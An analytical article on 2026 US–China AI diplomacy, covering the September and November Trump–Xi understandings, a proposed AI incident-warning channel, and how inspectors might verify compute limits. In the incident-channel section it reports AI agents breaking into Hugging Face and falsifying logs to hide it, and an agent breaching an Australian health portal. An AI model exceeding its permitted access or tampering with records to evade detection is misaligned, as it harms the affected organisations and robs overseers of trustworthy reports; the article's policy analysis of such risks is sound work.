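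Safer AI could also make a pact harder to reach. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader signs partly because it fears accidents in the laggard's laboratories. In the simplified example, if better safety methods reduced the harm of a race from 10 to 5 for each state, the pact would work only when the laggard's chance of winning was between 15 and 25 per cent, instead of between 10 and 30. If the harm fell to zero, a pact would not leave both states better off, whatever the gap between them.

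This isn't a good reason to keep AI dangerous, because a race with fewer accidents may be better than a pact that might never happen, and the rival could use the safety methods at once. But governments that hope to trade technology for limits on AI may want to negotiate those limits while each side still fears what the other might release by mistake.

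## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave the other any technology in return or agreed to inspections.

Xi has since reached two broader understandings with Donald Trump. In September 2026 they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. In November, according to an American official, they also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither country has promised to limit the AI it builds.

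### What the two presidents agreed

The AI talks began as part of trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, reports that the two teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September, just before Xi visited Washington. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the discussion was chaired by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the economic talks. According to the Chinese account, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump during the visit that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

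Each government then published its own version of the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House's version, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's. The governments also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News).

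Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent described the military agreement in a CNBC interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him at length. He referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

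| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks (September) | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| New channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military use (November) | Humans always involved, and no autonomy in major military actions | Not in any written statement |
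| AI in general (November) | Bessent had expected to exchange methods of testing models | AI should remain under human control, and the countries should cooperate more |

The September versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept using the term "AI". This could matter if anyone took the American term literally, because an agreement on systems far beyond human ability would cover nothing that exists today.

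The November accounts are much further apart. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement released after the meeting includes the military agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarizes the Chinese text at greater length, with much the same wording. Xi may well accept Bessent's version, but the wording attributed to him is so broad that a company could claim to follow it by keeping an off switch for its chatbot.

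Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Only the first version would cover the automatic ship guns that navies have used for decades against incoming missiles.

### What the agreements leave out

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. It isn't clear what counts as a major action, or what a person has to do to be "involved". The Maven-supported strikes on Iran averaged one target about every three minutes. An officer would be involved whether they examined each target or approved the whole list at once.

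Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He added that the PLA wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. A rule requiring careful human review would somewhat slow decisions in both the PLA and the American military. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which makes it hard to decide where the limits should be.

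The published terms of the September agreement don't state how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. Neither agreement provides for inspections or limits how powerful models may be, how fast a country may develop them, or how much compute it may use.

### How the incident channel could work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The channel can help only if several things happen:

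1. The company notices the break-in and works out that its own agent is responsible.
2. The company tells the US government.
3. American officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They reach someone in Beijing who understands the message and can pass it on.
5. Chinese officials believe it.

The first step can take too long in a crisis. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July but didn't learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

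Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already requires such reports at state level, but it generally gives developers 15 days to file them, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those deadlines could delay a warning from Washington to Beijing.

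Analysts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and wants both presidents to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

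Someone also has to answer the call. Triolo suggests technical staff at the countries' existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators.

The last step is difficult because an attacker would also claim that a break-in was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect an American call 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 60 per cent of the time after an attack. A call then raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). But an attacker would call much less often if the caller also had to hand over details that let China shut the agent out. If an attacker called 10 per cent of the time, a call would raise the chance of an accident to 90 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.0).

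A useful warning therefore has to include details, not just an apology, but those details might reveal what an American model can do or how an intruder could get into Chinese networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect such information.

#### A Chinese proposal for filling the gaps

The most detailed public agenda for the November talks came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reported that someone on the Chinese negotiating side said time had been too short in September to settle the specifics. It proposed that the two countries start by sorting AI risks into shared categories and levels of severity. They would have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of human control.

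Officials would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, and what should happen to a country that failed to report one. This order makes sense because they can't agree on how quickly to report a "major" incident until they agree on what counts as major. Consequences for not reporting would be the hardest to agree on, since a country would have to admit that it hid an incident or its rival would have to prove it. The reports would gradually build a record of how AI systems go wrong.

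Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could try cooperating with China before the slower federal government did. California has the reporting law and many of the largest AI companies, though it can't represent the US military.

In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. China already reviews models before release, and Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing them at that stage. Preventing an incident would also be better than reporting one promptly.

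### The November session and the meeting in Miami

The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. United Daily News reported that they had set it for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met. It's unclear whether the session took place, and therefore whether anyone has settled the questions left open in September.

The presidents' next chance to deal with them is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, which Trump will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had cut down the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for the two men to meet. On 4 December Trump told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek news site myportal.gr. But aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит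 саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes him telling Fox News that Xi was coming.

The two governments are expected to discuss trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Progress on the incident channel would be easy to announce alongside a trade deal, but a dispute over tariffs could push the channel off the agenda.

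### The case for coordination

AI accidents can cross borders whether or not governments cooperate. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government health data portals. A similar accident between the United States and China would be more dangerous because each already suspects the other of hacking it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

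A war over a misunderstanding would leave both countries worse off, so they share an interest in preventing one even if they disagree about everything else. This makes the incident channel more like Jervis's Stag Hunt than his Prisoner's Dilemma. A government might still be tempted to stay silent about an embarrassing failure, but it would gain far less from silence than from secretly training a stronger model.

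Coordination also doesn't have to strengthen the rival's army. A warning about an escaped agent gives the rival very little to use, unlike an H200 chip or a shared model. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes closer to sharing technology, but that kind of help has the strongest support in the race models.

The United States tightened its chip restrictions on China in the same week that the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access three days before the meeting, but Xi welcomed Trump at the airport. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the meeting, although their departments had helped draft the new restrictions. Someone who opposes every chip sale to China can therefore support these talks without contradiction.

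Neither country would lose much if the talks failed, which is one of Jervis's conditions for cooperation. A country that never receives a promised warning is about as badly off as before the channel existed. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

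Advocates of coordination usually want more than an incident channel. Such a channel might stop an accident from becoming a war, but it doesn't give developers more time to test their models or governments a reason to slow down. It also doesn't address American AI companies' calls for a slower pace.

### The case against expecting more

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Trump's position would be hard to reconcile with a binding limit on development, the most ambitious kind of coordination. But he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", which leaves room for warnings and shared testing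 methods.

Xi gives up little by making this call while China is behind. He hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, which would better show how much he wants an agreement.

American analysts expect little more from the current relationship. Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the chip licences, thinks the small results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

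Chan and McGuire disagree somewhat about how the American lead affects the talks. Chan thinks Trump feels freer to approve them because he is confident the United States is ahead. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Both could be right, since Chan is describing Washington's attitude and McGuire Beijing's.

Distrust is another obstacle. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it was afraid of losing the AI race. They predicted that Washington would tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway, and in November it did. In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said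 American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The history of the countries' military hotline is also discouraging. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the line in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on better crisis communications. If China cut off contact again during a dispute over Taiwan, an AI accident would be especially easy to mistake for an attack. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but nobody has tested one.

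The talks also depend on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge, we'll never have a problem." Trump has two years left in office, and a later president could easily ignore a military understanding that the public knows about mainly from a television interview.

### What inspectors would have to observe

Each country would want proof that the other was obeying a limit on AI development, and the kind of proof would depend on the limit. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by chips), the same threshold SB 53 uses to define frontier models. About 32,000 H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach that limit in 90 days. Inspectors could look for the chips, the electricity they use or the training run itself.

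| What inspectors observe | What they could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Electricity and buildings | Where the large data centres are | Many small sites, and the difference between training a model and running one |
| Training records | How much compute went into a model | Anything done on chips that nobody declared |

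#### Chips

Chips are the best place to start because few factories can make advanced ones. Nvidia and its suppliers know how many chips they have produced, but not always where they went. American inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips. The count would have to be accurate, since missing only about 5 per cent of the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would leave 32,000 chips uncounted.

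A chip could also help to verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But Beijing would probably be wary of any American chip that reported its position, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied building any backdoors.

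#### Electricity

With their servers and cooling, 32,000 H200s would draw about 50 megawatts. Analysts can already find many data centres of that size or larger from satellite images, building permits and power connections. They find it much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. Chips in a training run often draw power in step, which makes the load rise and fall in a pattern, but operators can smooth the load with batteries. A developer could also split the work among ten sites of 5 megawatts each. Training would probably be slower, but each site would look like an ordinary data centre.

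#### Training runs

Inspectors would need the owner's help to find out what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check that their snapshots matched the record, partly by repeating small pieces of the training.

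Inspectors can detect a secret run by examining a small random sample of chips, and the sample they need hardly changes with the size of the data centre. If a developer used 5 per cent of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who examined 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used for it. If the developer used 1 per cent, they would need to examine about 300 for the same chance.

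But inspectors can only pick from chips they know about, so even perfect records wouldn't reveal an undeclared data centre. The method would also need hardware that a determined government couldn't tamper with, and a way to protect the developer's secrets during the checks. Rival governments have never tried such a system on each other.

#### Whether the limit would stay useful

Better training methods would gradually weaken the agreement. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the limit in this example. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

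A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to police at first, since exceeding it in 90 days would take more than 300,000 H200s and about 500 megawatts. Current methods would have a good chance of finding a site that large. But the higher limit would also allow much more dangerous models.

#### Human control of weapons

None of these methods could verify compliance with the understanding Bessent described. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. Inspectors would have to examine the software of working weapons, which neither army is likely to allow.

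Each army has its own reasons to keep people involved, since commanders don't want a machine to start a war by mistake. But the PLA's distrust of its officers could lead it to give people a smaller role.
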